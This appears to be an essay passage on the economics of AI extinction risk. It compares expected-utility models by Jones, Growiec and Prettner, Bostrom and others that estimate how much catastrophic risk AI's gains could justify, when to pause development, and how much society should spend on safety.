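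Readers of StanislavKrym's post were divided about the delay. One suspected that it might fall in a natural gap between training runs. Another, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop on its own. He argued that if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, stopping alone makes the world less safe. That reasoning works whether AI is worth $1 trillion or $14 quadrillion, because it depends entirely on the difference between the two probabilities. Every company in the race has an interest in believing that AI is more likely to go well if it leads.

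## How much risk would the gains justify?

Published estimates of the highest chance of human extinction that AI's gains would justify include about 1 in 100,000, which is based on extra income being worth almost nothing compared with staying alive, and 97 percent if AI lets people live for 1,400 years.

Both calculations multiply the welfare in each possible outcome by its probability and add the results, a method called expected utility. If extinction counts as zero welfare, building AI is worthwhile when

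(1 − extinction risk) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

so

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

AI that doubled welfare would justify a risk of up to 50 percent, and AI that raised it by a quarter would justify up to 20 percent.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists compare income with survival using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from how much people pay to avoid small risks of death or how much they want to be paid to take them. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death. Together they want $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use roughly that figure when they write safety rules.

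If a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years of life are worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) divides this by annual consumption of about $40,000 per person and concludes that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises as people get richer, because they have less use for another dollar and more to enjoy in another year. How fast it rises depends on γ. If consumption doubled, a year of life would be worth 6.7 years of consumption at a γ of 1 (logarithmic utility), 13 at a γ of 2 and 25.5 at a γ of 3.

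### Jones's AI dilemma

In the first version of Jones's model, a society can run AI for as many years as it likes. Each year, consumption grows by 10 percent and there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. One more year of AI therefore adds 10 percent to all future consumption but risks losing 1 percent of all future life. The society should stop when

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate / yearly risk = 10

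The value starts at six, so running AI is worthwhile at first. With logarithmic utility, it reaches ten only after consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, the society stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, when the total risk is 2 percent.

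The 33 percent result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk is only five, and the society should never switch AI on for any of the three values of γ. The model also assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, lets ordinary growth of 2 percent continue after the AI is switched off. For a γ just above 1, this reduces the best running time from 37 years to 15 and the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

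Jones's second version includes ordinary growth from the start. AI raises growth permanently from 2 to 10 percent a year, and the whole extinction risk comes at once, when the society adopts it. Future welfare shrinks by 2 percent a year, half for impatience and half because 1 percent of people die each year. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, a year at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c. Adding up all future years gives

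Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

Highest acceptable risk: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent

If everyone had unlimited income, the future would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Growth can only raise its value from 325 to 350, so even infinite consumption tomorrow would justify a risk of at most 7.1 percent. With logarithmic utility, the value of the future has no such ceiling.

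| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Growth of 10 percent and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |

In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the acceptable risk for a γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less". That is right for a γ of 3, but the working paper gives 4 to 5 percent for a γ of 2. The difference matters because Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the extinction risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The lower estimate is almost exactly the maximum acceptable risk at a γ of 2.

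Jones prefers a γ above 1, partly because with logarithmic utility a society would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. This is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility for extreme gains, but the ceiling that a γ above 1 puts on utility may not be fixed. Houlden mentions Philip Trammell's objection that new products raise it. For example, even the richest person a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics.

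### Why longer lives change the answer

If AI also halves mortality, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years. Future welfare then shrinks by 1.5 percent a year instead of 2, so the future is worth 66.7 years of present welfare instead of 50. Even if incomes didn't change, the acceptable risk would be

1 − 50/66.7 = 25 percent

Faster growth adds only another 1.5 percentage points if γ is 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, and Jones notes that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A person who would otherwise die of cancer gains as much from a cure as they would lose in a catastrophe.

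This case for taking a large risk depends on the cures requiring general-purpose AI, with its dangers. If AI built only for medical research could safely halve mortality, general-purpose AI would add little beyond higher income, and the acceptable risk would fall back to a few percent. Jones's slides mention such narrow AI as a possible safety strategy.

### Why Growiec and Prettner accept almost no risk

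Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model but reach a much stricter conclusion. They assume that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and that people discount future welfare at 3 percent. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk is 45 percent, not far from Jones's figure. With a γ of 2, it is about 1 in 100,000, while Jones's is more than 4,000 times higher.

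The gap comes from how much a year of life is worth in each model, not from the ceiling on utility, which both models have when γ is 2. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years of consumption, to match the $10 million figure. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that life has zero value at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, so a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would be $1 a year and a year of life would be worth $2.2 billion.

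People don't behave as if a year of life were worth that much. With Jones's ratio of six, Growiec and Prettner's equations would give an acceptable risk of about 8 percent. Their result for a γ of 2 is therefore weak evidence that society should reject tiny risks, although other arguments might support that conclusion.

### Now, later or never?

Jones's limits apply to a choice between building AI now and never building it. If waiting makes AI safer, a society can refuse a risk today and still get most of the benefits later. Jones acknowledges this and says his calculations apply once further delay no longer lowers the risk.

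In his second version, with γ at 2 and ordinary growth continuing in the meantime, waiting one year is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points. A society might therefore accept a 4 percent risk if the only alternative were no AI, but still prefer to wait a year if that lowered the risk to 3.5 percent. If AI would also halve mortality, waiting means giving up more, and the risk has to fall by about 0.6 points.

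The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued both sides of this choice. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that a civilisation spread across the galaxies could support so many people that every year of delay loses a vast number of possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of that future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Someone who counts every possible future person equally should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

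Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who are alive now. He compares AI development to risky heart surgery, since 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive will eventually die without better medicine. People have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400, so the acceptable risk would be

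1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent

If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Discounting also lowers the limit, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, it falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

Even so, Bostrom often recommends waiting. If AI started with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and safety work lowered that risk by a tenth every year, existing people would do best to wait about eight months, or 2.6 years if they discounted at 3 percent. They should wait 9 to 11 years if the starting risk were 50 percent, and launch immediately if it were 5 percent.

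He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He also says that a full answer would need to consider future generations, which his paper leaves out.

In Jones's model, giving future people more weight through a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk if AI only raises incomes, but greatly increases it if AI also extends lives. In one case with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the limit falls from 7 to 3 percent without longer lives and rises from 30 to 91 percent with them. But this again assumes that the choice is between developing AI now and never developing it. If later generations would get the same medicine from safer AI a few decades afterwards, waiting would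 mainly harm people alive today.

Waiting also lets society learn how dangerous AI is. Suppose AI is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 percent risk of extinction, and a year of testing would show which. Building it now means an average risk of 5 percent, slightly above Jones's limit for a γ of 2. Waiting a year lets society build AI only if it is safe. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this kind of learning for technologies whose damage may be irreversible, and find that adoption should be gradual. Faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly if a more productive technology would also do more damage.

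### How much should society spend on safety?

Jones also asks how much it would be worth paying to make AI safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5 percent of GDP a year. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he adds that nobody knows whether that was the right amount.

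How much to spend depends on how far the money would reduce the risk, as well as on willingness to pay. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If people also care about one future generation as large as today's, the figure rises to 29.5 percent.

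Jones then ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn at random, including an extinction risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. It was zero in a third of runs, typically because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

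These percentages appear too high, because the model seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which are the most effective, would return only about 40 cents each, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

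Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The recommendation to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year would then apply to an extinction risk of 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and a risk of 5 percent would justify spending about 8 percent. Both 5 and 10 percent are median estimates in the survey of AI researchers, so Jones's case for very large spending still holds for readers who accept those estimates. It doesn't hold for readers who put the risk at 1 percent, unless safety work is more effective than he assumes or they also value future generations.

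Early spending may well be more effective. The model's assumption is about spending a whole year's GDP, so it is a poor guide to the effect of the first few billion dollars. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Jones suggests that $100 billion a year, a third of a percent of US GDP, would be easy to justify. Over ten years, that would total $1 trillion. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the extinction risk by 0.03 percentage points.

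Growiec and Prettner find that people with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because the economy in their model grows by 30 percent a year, so consumption would return to today's level in about seven years.

A greater risk of extinction can also make people spend less on preventing it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, argues that the threat makes people more impatient, since they may not live to benefit from an investment. This weakens their incentive to invest, including in prevention.

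### Objections to pricing extinction

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, such as 1 in 10,000. Those choices don't show what people would pay to avoid a risk of 1 in 10, and nobody with ordinary savings could pay $10 million to escape certain death. Applying the value to large risks is therefore a convenient assumption with little evidence behind it.

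Extinction may also be worse than the sum of individual deaths. Jones points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse, because civilization would survive the loss of 10 percent of people. Jones accepts that this view would justify more caution than his results do.

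In *Existential AI risk*, a commentary on Jones's spending model, Chevalier (2025) looks at what governments actually spend to prevent a global catastrophe. The United States has spent up to about $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids. Chevalier uses rough estimates of the danger and of how much this spending reduced it to calculate an implied value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure that Jones's model implies.

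The calculation probably understates the value, because it treats an asteroid that could destroy one city as if it would kill every American. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the result to about $1.2 million, which is still low. But spending may be low even if people care about extinction. As Chevalier notes, voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and each country benefits from asteroid defences that another country pays for. Both problems could be worse for AI, because nobody can measure the risk and a country that neglects safety may gain economically.

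A single value of γ also hides disagreement about who should decide how much risk to take. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption. In the first version of Jones's model, that person would run AI at a yearly risk of 2 percent, which the average American would refuse. Growiec and Prettner add that the leaders of AI companies, whose past successes suggest a taste for risk, may make the choice for everyone. Calculating the best risk for society as a whole doesn't establish anyone's right to impose it.

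### What can a dollar estimate contribute?

A dollar estimate shows whether the gain from AI is large enough to be worth some risk, but once the gain is large, its exact size hardly affects how much risk it would justify. For example, suppose, as Russell does, that world output stays flat without AI and is 9.87 times as large with it, and that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| γ | Acceptable extinction risk | If the yearly gain were twice as large |
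|---|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts equally) | 60% | 75% |
| 1 | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

For the same γ above 1, these limits are higher than Jones's, mainly because Russell's comparison assumes that nobody gets richer without AI. The calculation doesn't use the $14 quadrillion figure. The discount rate reduces welfare with and without AI in the same proportion, so it cancels out, leaving only the tenfold multiple.

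The estimate also contains no information about how likely extinction is or how much a delay would reduce that risk, and those numbers matter far more. If γ is 2, lowering the extinction risk from 5 to 4 percent is worth as much as raising Russell's income gain from tenfold to 35-fold.
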